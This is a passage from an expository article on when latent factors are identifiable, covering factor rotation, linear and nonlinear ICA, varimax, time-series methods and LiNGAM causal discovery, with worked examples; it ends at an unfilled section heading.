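# Identifiability of latent variables: when can different learners recover the same hidden factors?

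## What does it mean to identify a latent variable?

A latent variable is a quantity in a model that nobody measures directly but that is assumed to have produced the measurements. Psychologists attribute hundreds of test scores to a few abilities, biologists attribute the activity of thousands of genes to a few cellular processes, and researchers who train neural networks on images often assume that position, lighting and shape determine the pixels. In each case, an algorithm estimates these hidden quantities from the measurements. Identifiability theory is about whether the measurements determine them uniquely. If they do, two learners that fit the data perfectly must recover the same hidden factors, whatever their initial guesses. Otherwise, the learners can fit the data equally well but recover completely different factors.

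Statisticians encountered this problem decades ago in factor analysis, which explains many correlated measurements by a few hidden factors. It has returned with deep learning, because a generative model can produce convincing images or protein structures even when its internal variables have no clear meaning. Moran and Aragam (2026) point out in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* that two such models can produce identical distributions of data from completely different internal mechanisms.

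### The model and the definition

Write $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ for the latent variables, also called factors, $x$ for the observations, and $f$ for the mixing function that turns one into the other:

$$x = f(s).$$

In a gene-expression study, $x$ lists the expression levels of the genes, and each coordinate of $s$ stands for a biological process. Turning on a process changes the levels of the genes that take part in it. The learner sees many samples of $x$ but knows neither $f$ nor $s$. We assume for now that $f$ is invertible and there is no noise, so each observation comes from exactly one setting of the factors.

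The formal definition concerns parameters. A model is a family of distributions $P_\theta$ over the observations, one for each value of the parameter $\theta$. It is identifiable if the map from parameters to distributions is one-to-one:

$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2.$$

For $x = f(s)$, the parameter consists of the mixing function together with the distribution of the factors.

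Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate the definition with a coin that lands heads with probability $\theta$. In the limit of endless tosses, the share of heads equals $\theta$, so two different biases can't produce the same data, and the model is identifiable. Suppose instead that a computer program draws a hidden number $z$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then prints "heads" if $z$ is above zero and "tails" otherwise. The probability of heads is $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This probability is about 84% whether $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 1 or both 10. No number of tosses can distinguish the two settings, because the data determine only the ratio $\mu/\sigma$.

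One could make the second model identifiable by fixing $\sigma = 1$ by convention. Statisticians often do this. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026), for example, normalizes its latent variables to remove an arbitrary choice of units, though this leaves the rotation of the factors undetermined. Such a convention is harmless when the units mean nothing. But analysts who set $\sigma = 1$ will all report $\mu = 1$ for a program that actually runs with $\mu = 10$.

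In the coin program, even someone who knows both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ cannot recover the individual draws of $z$, because a head implies only that $z$ was positive. *Beyond ICA* (2026) distinguishes between recovering the latent distribution, the mechanism that generates the data, and the latent values themselves. When $f$ is invertible and noiseless, anyone who knows $f$ can invert it to compute the latent values from the observations. With noise, even perfect knowledge of the mechanism gives only a probability distribution over the factors behind each observation.

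### What the data leave open

Taken strictly, the definition almost never holds for latent variables. Pick any invertible function $m$, apply it to the factors, and undo it inside the mixing function:

$$x = f(s) = (f \circ m^{-1})(m(s)).$$

The factors $m(s)$ with the mixing function $f \circ m^{-1}$ generate the same data as $s$ with $f$, so no learner can tell which pair is the true one unless something rules $m$ out. Moran and Aragam call $m$ an indeterminacy transformation if the new mixing function and the new factor distribution both belong to the model. If the model allows only linear mixing, for example, cubing a factor is not an indeterminacy transformation, because undoing the cube would require a nonlinear mixing function. Restricting the mixing functions or the factor distributions shrinks the set of indeterminacies. The other way to shrink it is to use richer data, such as samples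 from several experimental conditions, because every candidate solution must then fit all the conditions at once.

Some indeterminacy usually remains, so theorems establish that the factors are identifiable "up to" a class of transformations. If a learner returns $\hat{s} = h(s)$, the class is the set of functions $h$ that the data can't exclude. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) uses an electrical circuit as a running example. Its factors are ambient temperature $T$, resistance $R$, current $I$ and voltage $V$, and the learner sees them only through sensor readings. The table adapts and extends this example.

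| Recovery up to | Relation to the true factors | What a learner might return |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and scaling | Each coordinate is a nonzero multiple of one factor, in unknown order | $(2T,\ -R,\ 0.5I,\ 3V)$ |
| Elementwise functions | Each coordinate is an invertible function of one factor, in unknown order | $(\tanh T,\ R^3,\ \sqrt[3]{I},\ \sinh V)$ |
| Blocks | Groups stay apart; inside a group anything invertible may happen | $(T+R,\ T-R,\ I+V^3,\ V)$ |
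| An invertible linear map | Each coordinate may be a weighted sum of all the factors | $A\,(T, R, I, V)^\top$ |
| No useful recovery | Any invertible function of all the factors at once | An arbitrary nonlinear scramble |

The rows run roughly from strong to weak, but a row doesn't always imply the ones below it. Recovery up to permutation and scaling implies every row below it. Elementwise recovery implies block recovery, which *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes as weaker but often more realistic. Neither elementwise nor linear recovery implies the other. A learner that returns $\tanh T$ has isolated the temperature but distorted its scale nonlinearly. A learner that returns $A(T, R, I, V)^\top$ hasn't isolated any factor, but a suitable weighted sum of its coordinates recovers the temperature exactly. The two ambiguities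 can also occur together. The basic guarantee in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, a much-used result from 2019, leaves both an elementwise function of each factor and an invertible matrix undetermined. Further conditions on the factors' distribution often reduce the matrix to a permutation.

The original papers use "affine" in different senses. Joshi and colleagues use it for any invertible matrix plus an offset, which the table calls linear recovery. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) uses "affine-identifiability" for recovery up to permutation, scaling and shift, which is a far stronger claim.

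### Estimation and interpretation

Identifiability is a property of the model, as Hyvärinen and colleagues stress, not of the method used to fit it. It concerns what unlimited data would determine, whereas estimation concerns whether an actual algorithm finds the solution from finite data. Ten tosses of a fair coin may well give seven heads and an estimate of 0.7, but the bias is identifiable, so more tosses will correct the error. In the Gaussian program, no number of tosses can determine $\mu$ and $\sigma$. A fitting routine will still return values for them, but these may reflect only where its search began. Proofs that an estimator converges to the truth therefore normally start by assuming identifiability.

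Identifiability also differs from interpretability. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. These directions are normally well defined, but they often don't correspond to anything scientists have a name for. Even a factor with a name can be ambiguous. Moran and Aragam note that "size" may refer to physical size, file size or the size of a population.

The difficulty is subtler in the circuit. Its four factors have only two degrees of freedom, because resistance depends on temperature by a fixed law and voltage is current times resistance. A learner that returned only $T$ and $I$ would lose no information. Whether there are two "true" factors or four depends on the level of description somebody wants, and Joshi and colleagues argue that we can't settle this from the representation alone.

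### Agreement and correctness

So far "identifiable" has covered two claims, and one can hold without the other. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) name them separately in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the representation functions that two trainings of the same model produce, each reaching the lowest possible expected loss. The model is statistically identifiable up to a class of transformations if, for every such pair, $r_1 = h \circ r_2$ for some $h$ in the class. It is structurally identifiable up to that class if, for every such $r_1$, $h \circ r_1 = s$ for some $h$ in the class, where $s$ denotes the factors that generated the data. Both definitions also allow a small error in the match.

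The first notion comes from the textbook definition in statistics. Nelson and colleagues trace the second to econometrics, where Koopmans and Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure within a model could have generated the observed distribution.

If two representations each match the truth up to an invertible linear map, they also match each other up to such a map, because undoing one map and applying the other turns the first representation into the second. But learners can agree without being correct, as Nelson and colleagues show with a misspecified regression. Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$, with $x$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learner can fit only straight lines. With unlimited data and squared error, every learner returns the same wrong function, $y = x - 1/6$.

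The same thing happens with latent factors. Take two independent factors of unit variance and mix them:

$$x_1 = 2s_1 + s_2, \qquad x_2 = s_1 + 2s_2.$$

Two laboratories run PCA on unlimited data. The direction of greatest variance is $x_1 + x_2$, which equals $3(s_1 + s_2)$, and the other direction is $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $s_1 - s_2$. Both laboratories therefore report the sum and the difference of the factors, up to sign and scale, and neither reports $s_1$ or $s_2$. They agree because PCA selects directions of high variance, a criterion unrelated to how the data arose. Both have recovered the factors up to a linear map, since a weighted sum of their outputs returns each factor, but neither has recovered them coordinate by coordinate. A claim that two learners found the same thing, or the right thing, is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the class of transformations allowed.

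### Causal vocabulary

The factors in that example were independent, but factors often influence one another, as temperature influences resistance in the circuit. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly, and the arrows never form a loop. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, giving it as a function of its direct causes, called its parents, and its own noise term.

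An intervention changes one of these equations and leaves the rest unchanged. A perfect intervention removes a variable's dependence on its parents. In the circuit, an engineer could do this by replacing the resistor with one whose resistance doesn't vary with temperature. A soft intervention changes the dependence without removing it, for example by using a resistor made of an alloy whose resistance varies half as much with temperature.

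Finding the factors does not by itself determine the causal arrows between them. Any joint distribution of temperature and resistance can be factored as $p(T)\,p(R \mid T)$ or as $p(R)\,p(T \mid R)$, and the distribution alone gives no reason to prefer the first. Moran and Aragam call recovery of the arrows "causal identifiability" and recovery of the mixing function and the factor distribution "statistical identifiability". Nelson and colleagues use the second term differently, and below, "statistical" always refers to agreement between training runs.

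### Scoring recovery

To test whether a method recovers factors, researchers usually generate artificial data from known factors and compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). They correlate every learned coordinate with every true factor, pair coordinates with factors one-to-one to maximize the sum of absolute correlations, and average those correlations over the pairs. A score of 1 is meant to indicate recovery up to permutation and scaling. With rank correlations instead of ordinary ones, the score is also 1 when each learned coordinate is a strictly increasing or decreasing function of its paired factor. For linear recovery, the usual measure is $R^2$, the share of variance in the true factors that a linear prediction from the learned coordinates explains.

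A learner can get a high MCC without unmixing the factors at all. In the mixture above, a learner that returns $x_1$ and $x_2$ unchanged scores 0.89, because each observation has a correlation of $2/\sqrt{5}$ with its main factor. If the factors themselves have a correlation of 0.9, the same learner scores 0.99. This is a serious problem for causal work, where factors that influence one another are normally correlated.

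Joshi and colleagues prove the general point for a representation that mixes its factors linearly, and they report other failures from experiments with artificial encoders. An encoder that kept one factor and discarded the rest still scored 1.0, because the MCC counts only matched pairs. Pure noise scored 0.83 when there were as many learned coordinates as factors and only twice as many samples as coordinates. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) uses the MCC to compare features inside neural networks with known concepts. It guards against the first problem by choosing the best feature for each concept on one dataset and measuring the correlations on another in which the concepts vary independently.

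## When can factors be recovered from linear mixtures?

The oldest results concern mixing functions that are just matrices. In classical factor analysis, every measurement is a weighted sum of the factors plus noise:

$$x = As + \varepsilon.$$

The factors in $s$ are uncorrelated Gaussian variables with unit variance. Psychologists call the entries of $A$ loadings. If $x$ holds a student's marks on many exam questions, two factors might stand for linguistic and mathematical ability, and a question's loadings measure how much its mark depends on each.

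### Rotating Gaussian factors

To see what goes wrong, leave out the noise and let the mixing matrix be orthogonal, which means that it only rotates or reflects the factors. Call it $U$. The density of independent standard Gaussians depends only on the distance from the origin, and $U$ doesn't change distances. As Hyvärinen and colleagues show, the density of the data is therefore

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{n/2}}\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lVert U^\top x\rVert^2} = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{n/2}}\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

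The matrix has dropped out, so any sample, however large, is equally likely under every rotation.

Putting the noise back doesn't help identify $A$. If the noise has covariance $\Psi$, the data have covariance $AA^\top + \Psi$. Münch, van de Wiel and colleagues (2021), in *Semi-supervised empirical Bayes group-regularized factor regression*, point out that applying an orthogonal matrix $H$ to the loadings leaves this covariance unchanged, since $(AH)(AH)^\top = AA^\top$. A Gaussian distribution is determined by its mean and covariance, so Gaussian data can't distinguish $A$ from $AH$. With $n$ measurements and $n$ factors, the covariance matrix has only $n(n+1)/2$ distinct entries, while $A$ has $n^2$. The shortfall is $n(n-1)/2$, the number of angles needed to specify a rotation.

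Psychometricians still chose particular rotations. Louis Leon Thurstone, who developed multiple factor analysis in the 1930s, looked for the rotation with the most zeros in the factor matrix, which he called simple structure. In 1958 Henry Kaiser turned this into a formula, varimax, which maximizes the variance of the squared loadings so that each factor has a few large loadings and many near zero. Other formulas include quartimax and oblimin. *An Overview of Statistical Data Analysis* (2019) describes factor axes as "mathematical structures and not laws of nature" and therefore recommends whichever solution is easiest to interpret.

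Rohe and Zeng (2020) recount in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that Charles Spearman and many statisticians objected to rotating factors at all. In 1956 Anderson and Rubin formalized the objection by proving that all rotations fit equally well under the Gaussian model. Two analysts who both use varimax will normally report the same loadings, but only because they share a criterion, like the two laboratories that both ran PCA. A third analyst who uses quartimax may report different factors, and the data can't determine which factors are correct.

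### Independent components

Independent component analysis (ICA) keeps the linear mixing but assumes that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian. The basic model, $x = As$, has as many measurements $x$ as factors $s$ and no noise. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce it with the example of two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to separate the voices without knowing the weights.

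Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, defined ICA as the search for a linear transformation whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. PCA only makes them uncorrelated, which is a much weaker condition. ICA's guarantee rests on a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich proved in the early 1950s. As given by Ni (2026) in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, the theorem is that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums must be Gaussian.

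Suppose a learner finds independent outputs $\hat{s}$. Mixing and unmixing are both linear, so $\hat{s} = Ms$ for some invertible matrix $M$, and each output is a weighted sum of the true factors. By the theorem, a non-Gaussian factor can enter only one output. If all the factors are non-Gaussian, two factors can't share an output, because another output would then contain no factors and $M$ would not be invertible. The learner has then recovered the factors up to order and scale.

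Hyvärinen and colleagues give a shorter proof, for factors with smooth densities, in which it is easy to see where the Gaussian case fails. First, whiten: scale the factors and the outputs to unit variance. Independent outputs are uncorrelated, so their covariance matrix is the identity. It also equals $MM^\top$, which makes $M$ orthogonal. (In practice, analysts whiten the measurements before they run ICA, and then have only a rotation left to find. With two factors this is a single angle.)

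Next, write the density of the outputs in terms of the factors. Since $s = M^\top \hat{s}$ and an orthogonal matrix preserves volume,

$$\log p(\hat{s}) = \sum_i \log p_i(s_i), \qquad s_i = \sum_j M_{ji}\,\hat{s}_j,$$

where $p_i$ is the density of factor $i$. The outputs are independent, so the left-hand side must also be a sum of functions of one output each. Differentiating such a sum with respect to one output and then another gives zero. Doing the same on the right gives

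$$\sum_i M_{ki} M_{li}\, d_i = 0 \quad \text{for } k \neq l, \qquad d_i = (\log p_i)''(s_i).$$

Together these equations mean that $M D M^\top$ is a diagonal matrix, where $D$ has $d_1, \dots, d_n$ on its diagonal.

But $MDM^\top$ is also an eigenvalue decomposition of this diagonal matrix, with the columns of $M$ as eigenvectors and the $d_i$ as eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues all differ, its eigenvectors all lie along the coordinate axes. Each column of $M$ then has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so the outputs are the true factors in some order, possibly with flipped signs.

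Whether the $d_i$ can differ depends on the densities of the factors. The log density of a standard Gaussian is $-s^2/2$ plus a constant, so its second derivative is −1 everywhere. If all the factors are Gaussian, $D = -I$ and $MDM^\top = -I$ for every orthogonal $M$, so the equations don't rule out any orthogonal $M$. For any other smooth density, the second derivative varies with $s$ and, by continuity, takes every value in some interval. Since the equations hold at every point, we can choose a point where the $d_i$ are all different.

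One Gaussian factor doesn't prevent recovery, because its $d_i$ stays at −1 and we choose the other $d_i$ to avoid that value. Two Gaussian factors produce a repeated eigenvalue, which Moran and Aragam note is enough to break the identifiability of $A$. The two Gaussian factors can then be recovered only up to a rotation among themselves, but the non-Gaussian ones can still be recovered individually.

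### Two uniform factors

Two independent uniform factors illustrate the information that Gaussian factors lack. Each ranges from $-\sqrt{3}$ to $\sqrt{3}$, so it has unit variance. The proof above doesn't cover these factors as it stands because their density jumps at the edges, but the Darmois–Skitovich theorem does.

Excess kurtosis measures one kind of departure from a Gaussian. For a variable $y$ with mean zero and unit variance it is $E[y^4] - 3$, which is 0 for a Gaussian and $9/5 - 3 = -1.2$ for a uniform variable. Hyvärinen and Oja use two of its properties: the kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a variable by $\alpha$ multiplies its kurtosis by $\alpha^4$. For the combination $y = s_1\cos t + s_2\sin t$, which looks at the data along a direction at angle $t$, this gives

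$$\text{excess kurtosis} = -1.2\,(\cos^4 t + \sin^4 t).$$

| Angle from the first true axis | Two uniform factors | Two Gaussian factors |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −1.20 | 0 |
| 15° | −1.05 | 0 |
| 30° | −0.75 | 0 |
| 45° | −0.60 | 0 |
| 90° | −1.20 | 0 |

The direction along which the data's excess kurtosis is farthest from zero is a true axis. The central limit theorem gives the intuition. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to a Gaussian than its parts are, so the least Gaussian directions are the unmixed ones. With two Gaussian factors, excess kurtosis is zero in every direction and can't identify the axes.

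The same calculation solves the problem in the earlier PCA example, where both laboratories reported the sum and difference of the factors. If the factors are uniform, each principal component, scaled to unit variance, has an excess kurtosis of −0.6. Rotating the components by a further 45° brings both values to −1.2 and separates $s_1$ from $s_2$.

Kurtosis is a fragile measure of non-Gaussianity because a few outliers can dominate it. Some non-Gaussian distributions also have zero excess kurtosis, so a method that relies on kurtosis won't find factors with these distributions, even though they are identifiable. A more general criterion is mutual information, which is zero only when the outputs are independent. *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis* splits mutual information, for linear transformations, into a term for correlation and a term for non-Gaussianity.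 Once whitening has removed the correlations, minimizing dependence amounts to maximizing non-Gaussianity.

ICA still can't establish that the factors behind the data were independent. If a correlated pair, $s_1$ and $s_1 + s_2$, had generated the same data through an adjusted matrix, every analyst using ICA would report $s_1$ and $s_2$. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) notes that independence can be too strong an assumption, and describes a weaker one that requires independence only between groups of factors.

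### Varimax reconsidered

Kurtosis also explains why varimax worked better than its critics expected. Analysts can apply varimax to the factor scores (one row per student) as well as to the loadings. When the scores are white, varimax maximizes the sum of their fourth powers, and therefore their total kurtosis. Rohe and Zeng prove that, given the full distribution of the factors, varimax recovers independent factors up to order and sign if each has positive excess kurtosis.

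Sparse factors satisfy the condition. If a variable has a finite fourth moment and equals zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, it has positive excess kurtosis. So when Thurstone advised analysts to look for zeros, he was unknowingly telling them to check an identifiability condition. He told them to plot pairs of factors and look for points along "radial streaks". Rohe and Zeng found such streaks in the principal components of 300,000 New York Times articles, and varimax rotated them onto the axes. The streaks are good evidence that the components aren't Gaussian, but not that the topics behind them are independent.

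Varimax fails on the uniform factors. Each estimated factor has an excess kurtosis of −1.2 at the correct rotation and −0.6 at 45°. Varimax maximizes the total, so it chooses 45°, the worst possible angle. Two analysts with unlimited data would therefore agree perfectly on the wrong factors.

Near the Gaussian case, the guarantee also requires many more samples. Han (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, derives a sample size that suffices for varimax to recover the rotation. Near zero excess kurtosis, this size grows roughly as one over the square of the excess kurtosis, so halving the excess kurtosis about quadruples the sample size. Han leaves open whether fewer samples would suffice. Statisticians still rely on the result. For example, *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) uses varimax as one way to fix the rotation in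 factor models with missing data.

### Using time instead of shape

Even Gaussian factors can be recovered if the data are a time series with the right structure. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe two ways to do this, both of which end with an eigenvalue decomposition.

The first uses autocorrelation, the correlation of a factor with its own past. Let $x(t) = U s(t)$ be whitened data with $U$ orthogonal, and let $\rho_i$ be the correlation of factor $i$ with its value one step earlier. Independent factors are uncorrelated across time as well, so

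$$E[x(t)\,x(t-1)^\top] = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\rho_1, \dots, \rho_n)\,U^\top.$$

The left-hand side can be estimated from the data. If the $\rho_i$ all differ, its eigenvectors are the columns of $U$, up to order and sign. Suppose one factor drifts slowly, with an autocorrelation of 0.9, and another fluctuates quickly, with an autocorrelation of 0.2. A direction halfway between them has an autocorrelation of 0.55, so the analyst can find the slow factor by looking for the direction with the highest autocorrelation. If two Gaussian factors have identical autocorrelations at every lag, the rotation between them cannot be determined from the data.

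The second route uses changes in variance. Suppose the two factors have variances 1.5 and 0.5 in the first half of a recording and 0.5 and 1.5 in the second. Over the whole recording both have unit variance, so the covariance matrix doesn't determine the rotation $U$. In the first half alone, the covariance matrix is $U\,\mathrm{diag}(1.5, 0.5)\,U^\top$, whose eigenvalues differ, so its eigenvectors determine $U$ up to the order and signs of its columns. The variances have to change in different proportions, because if both doubled, the eigenvalues would still be equal. Brain recordings and financial returns often have variances that change over time. Both kinds of time structure reappear in the theory of nonlinear mixtures.

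### From mixing to causal direction

ICA can also determine which of two measured variables causes the other. The hidden factors in this case are the variables' unobserved noise terms, and the measurements are linear mixtures of them.

Take temperature $T$ and resistance $R$, in units where $R = 0.8\,T + e_R$ and $T = e_T$. For Gaussian noise, a model with the arrow reversed fits equally well. Shimizu, Hyvärinen and colleagues (2012), in *Discovery of non-gaussian linear causal models using ICA*, show that non-Gaussian noise removes this ambiguity. They call their model LiNGAM, for linear non-Gaussian acyclic model. It collects the causal strengths in a matrix $B$:

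$$x = Bx + e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = (I - B)\,x.$$

This is an ICA problem, in which the noise terms are the factors and $W = I - B$ is the unmixing matrix. ICA recovers the rows of $W$ in unknown order and scale. For the circuit, it might return

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.6 & -2 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The true $W$ has ones on its diagonal, because each variable contains its own noise term with weight one, so the zero in the bottom right corner means the rows are in the wrong order. Swapping them and dividing each by its diagonal entry gives rows $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.8, 1)$. $B$ therefore has a single nonzero entry, 0.8, for the effect of temperature on resistance. Shimizu and colleagues prove that, for any number of variables, exactly one ordering of the rows avoids zeros on the diagonal if the causal graph has no loops.

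Regression shows the same asymmetry. Let $Y = X + e$, with $X$ and $e$ independent and both uniform as before. Regressing $Y$ on $X$ leaves the residual $e$, which is independent of $X$. Regressing $X$ on $Y$ leaves the residual $(X - e)/2$, which is uncorrelated with $Y$ but not independent of it. This residual must be zero when $Y$ is at its maximum, but can be anything from $-\sqrt{3}$ to $\sqrt{3}$ when $Y$ is zero. Ni derives the general case from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. $Y$ and the backward residual each contain both noise terms, so they can be independent only if the noise is Gaussian.

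The causal direction matters for predicting the effects of interventions. Ni shows that Gaussian data from a chain where $X$ affects $Y$ and $Y$ affects $W$ also fit two other graphs. In both of them, changing $X$ would have no effect on $W$.

LiNGAM's main weakness is the assumption that no hidden variable influences two measured ones. Such a variable adds a component to the mixture, which then has more components than measurements. *Bayesian ICA for Causal Discovery* (2026) lists many extensions that handle hidden variables, loops or time series. Shimizu and colleagues tested the original method on simulated data with up to eight variables, and it often failed on small samples but was almost flawless on large ones. They generated the noise by raising the magnitude of Gaussian draws to powers between 0.5 and 0.8 or between 1.2 and 2, so the tests excluded nearly Gaussian noise. Ni expects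 finite samples with such noise to carry little information about causal direction. A user can check whether the estimated noise terms are independent and whether the matrix fits a graph without loops. Failing either check refutes the model, but passing both doesn't confirm it, and Shimizu and colleagues concede that only experiments can.

Other assumptions can determine the causal direction even for Gaussian data. Ni describes a 2014 result by Peters and Bühlmann that requires only that all the noise terms have the same variance. In $Y = X + e$, where $X$ and $e$ have unit variance, $Y$ has variance 2. Under this assumption, the effect has the variance contributed by its cause plus its own noise, so the variable with the smaller variance, $X$, must be the cause. But recording $Y$ in units twice as large reduces its variance to 0.5. The reversed model, with $Y$ as the cause, then satisfies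 the assumption, since both noise terms have variance 0.5. Two analysts with unlimited Gaussian data, one working in each unit, would therefore infer opposite directions, and both models would fit perfectly. To agree on the direction, they would first have to agree on the units in which the noise terms have equal variance.

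## Why does independence fail to identify nonlinear factors?

Linear ICA succeeds because linear functions are so restricted that almost any linear mixing of independent, non-Gaussian factors makes the outputs dependent. If the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function and the other assumptions stay the same (independent factors, no noise, and samples drawn independently from one fixed distribution), independence identifies almost nothing.

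Non-Gaussianity no longer helps, because a nonlinear learner can give each output any distribution, Gaussian included. If a variable $y$ has cumulative distribution function $F$, then $F(y)$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and applying another variable's inverse distribution function to $F(y)$ gives the result that variable's distribution. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) points out that this defeats linear ICA's search for the least Gaussian directions. This loss alone would be minor, because distorting each factor separately doesn't mix them, but nonlinear functions can also mix the factors thoroughly while keeping the outputs independent.

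### Darmois's construction

Darmois, whose theorem with Skitovich underlies linear ICA, also found the basic counterexample for nonlinear mixtures, which Hyvärinen and colleagues date to 1952. With two observations $x_1$ and $x_2$, he used the conditional distribution function

$$g(\xi_1, \xi_2) = P(x_2 < \xi_2 \mid x_1 = \xi_1)$$

to define a new variable $z = g(x_1, x_2)$. This $z$ is the rank of $x_2$ among all the observations with the same $x_1$. A value of 0.9 means that $x_2$ is larger than in 90% of them. Whatever the value of $x_1$, these ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $x_1$ carries no information about $z$ and the two are independent. Nothing is lost either, since anyone who knows $x_1$ and the rank can look up $x_2$. The learner has found two independent components that explain the data perfectly, and it did so by simply declaring the first measurement to be a factor.

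Here is a case where we can write everything down. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let

$$x_1 = s_1 + s_2, \qquad x_2 = s_2.$$

If the total $x_1$ is at most 1, then $x_2$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $x_1$. Its rank is $z = x_2/x_1$, the second factor's share of the total. If the total is above 1, $x_2$ lies between $x_1 - 1$ and 1, and the rank is $(x_2 - x_1 + 1)/(2 - x_1)$. The total isn't uniform, but applying its distribution function to it gives a uniform variable $u$, which equals $x_1^2/2$ for totals up to 1 and $1 - (2 - x_1)^2/2$ above that.

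Now $u$ and $z$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, like the true factors, but they aren't the true factors. When $s_1 = 0.2$ and $s_2 = 0.6$, the learner outputs $u = 0.32$ and $z = 0.75$. Raising $s_1$ to 0.4 without changing $s_2$ changes both outputs, to $u = 0.50$ and $z = 0.60$.

Suppose a second laboratory applies the same method but starts from $x_2$. For a given $x_2$, the total $x_1$ is uniform between $x_2$ and $x_2 + 1$, so its rank is $x_1 - x_2 = s_1$. This laboratory recovers both factors exactly. Both laboratories have the same unlimited data, and each has a model that reproduces those data perfectly from two independent uniform variables. Their factors differ, and neither laboratory can tell from the data which factors are right.

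With more than two measurements, the learner ranks $x_3$ among data points that share both $x_1$ and $x_2$, and so on. It can also use a function $h(x_1, x_2)$, such as $x_1 + x_2^3$, as the first coordinate and construct a second one by ranking. Practically any function of the data can therefore be one of a set of independent components, since it only has to be smooth and form part of an invertible change of coordinates.

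In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that infinitely many solutions always exist if the mixing functions are unrestricted, and they constructed families of these solutions. Their 1999 journal paper generalized Darmois's construction and became the standard reference for the problem. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the outcome as "absurd", because independence alone would let us call any observed variable an independent component.

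Darmois's construction needs as many observed variables as factors. A photograph has thousands of pixels and perhaps a dozen factors, and *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) notes that the construction doesn't directly produce a false solution when the numbers differ. Having more pixels than factors doesn't solve the problem, though, because one can scramble the factors themselves and let the mixing function undo the scrambling.

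### Scrambling the factors without changing their distribution

Start with two independent standard Gaussian factors. A fixed rotation, the old problem of factor analysis, at least leaves the factors linearly recoverable. A nonlinear learner can go further and rotate each point by an angle $\theta$ that depends on its distance $r$ from the origin:

$$m(s) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta(r) & -\sin\theta(r) \\ \sin\theta(r) & \cos\theta(r) \end{pmatrix} s, \qquad r = \lVert s \rVert.$$

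The map $m$ rotates each circle around the origin by an angle that depends on the circle's radius. Points drawn from a standard Gaussian are spread evenly around each circle, and rotation keeps them evenly spread, so $m(s)$ has the same distribution as $s$. The map is also invertible because it preserves each point's distance $r$ from the origin, so we can compute $r$ from $m(s)$ and rotate the point back.

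If $\theta(r) = r^2$, in radians, the point $(1, 0)$ turns by 1 radian and lands at $(0.54, 0.84)$. The point $(2, 0)$ turns by 4 radians and lands at $(-1.31, -1.51)$. So raising the first factor from 1 to 2, with the second fixed at zero, changes both outputs from positive to negative.

Even linear recovery now fails. Let $\theta(r) = kr^2$, where $k$ sets the strength of the swirl. Because $r^2/2$ has an exponential distribution, we can calculate how much of a true factor's variance the best weighted sum of the outputs explains:

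$$R^2 = \frac{1}{(1 + 4k^2)^2}.$$

A gentle swirl with $k = 0.1$ leaves 92%, but one with $k = 1$ leaves 4%. The model fits the data perfectly for every value of $k$.

Gaussian factors might look like a special case that one could exclude, as linear ICA does. But distribution functions extend the trick to any independent factors with densities. For factors that are uniform between 0 and 1, it takes three steps:

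1. Apply $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard Gaussian's distribution function, to each factor. This gives independent standard Gaussians.
2. Rotate them. A fixed rotation is enough here, because the steps on either side of it are nonlinear.
3. Apply $\Phi$ to each coordinate, which makes the results uniform again.

With a rotation of 45°, the point $(0.5, 0.5)$ stays where it is because step 1 maps it to the origin, which the rotation leaves fixed. If only the first factor is raised, to 0.84, step 1 gives about $(1, 0)$, step 2 gives $(0.71, 0.71)$, and step 3 gives $(0.76, 0.76)$, so again changing one factor changes both outputs.

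When we rotated uniform factors directly, the rotation changed their excess kurtosis, so we could detect it. If we instead map the factors to Gaussians, rotate them, and map them back, the outputs are exactly uniform and independent, just like the true factors. No statistic of the outputs' distribution, including excess kurtosis and mutual information, can then distinguish them from the true factors.

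The scrambling can also be local. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) gives a counterexample with non-Gaussian factors whose density is constant in the middle and falls off like a Gaussian on both sides. Where two such factors both have constant density, their joint density is also constant, so a swirl that fades to zero before the edge of this region leaves the distribution unchanged. A learner that found such a solution would report the true factors for some observations and a mixture of them for others.

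### The impossibility theorem

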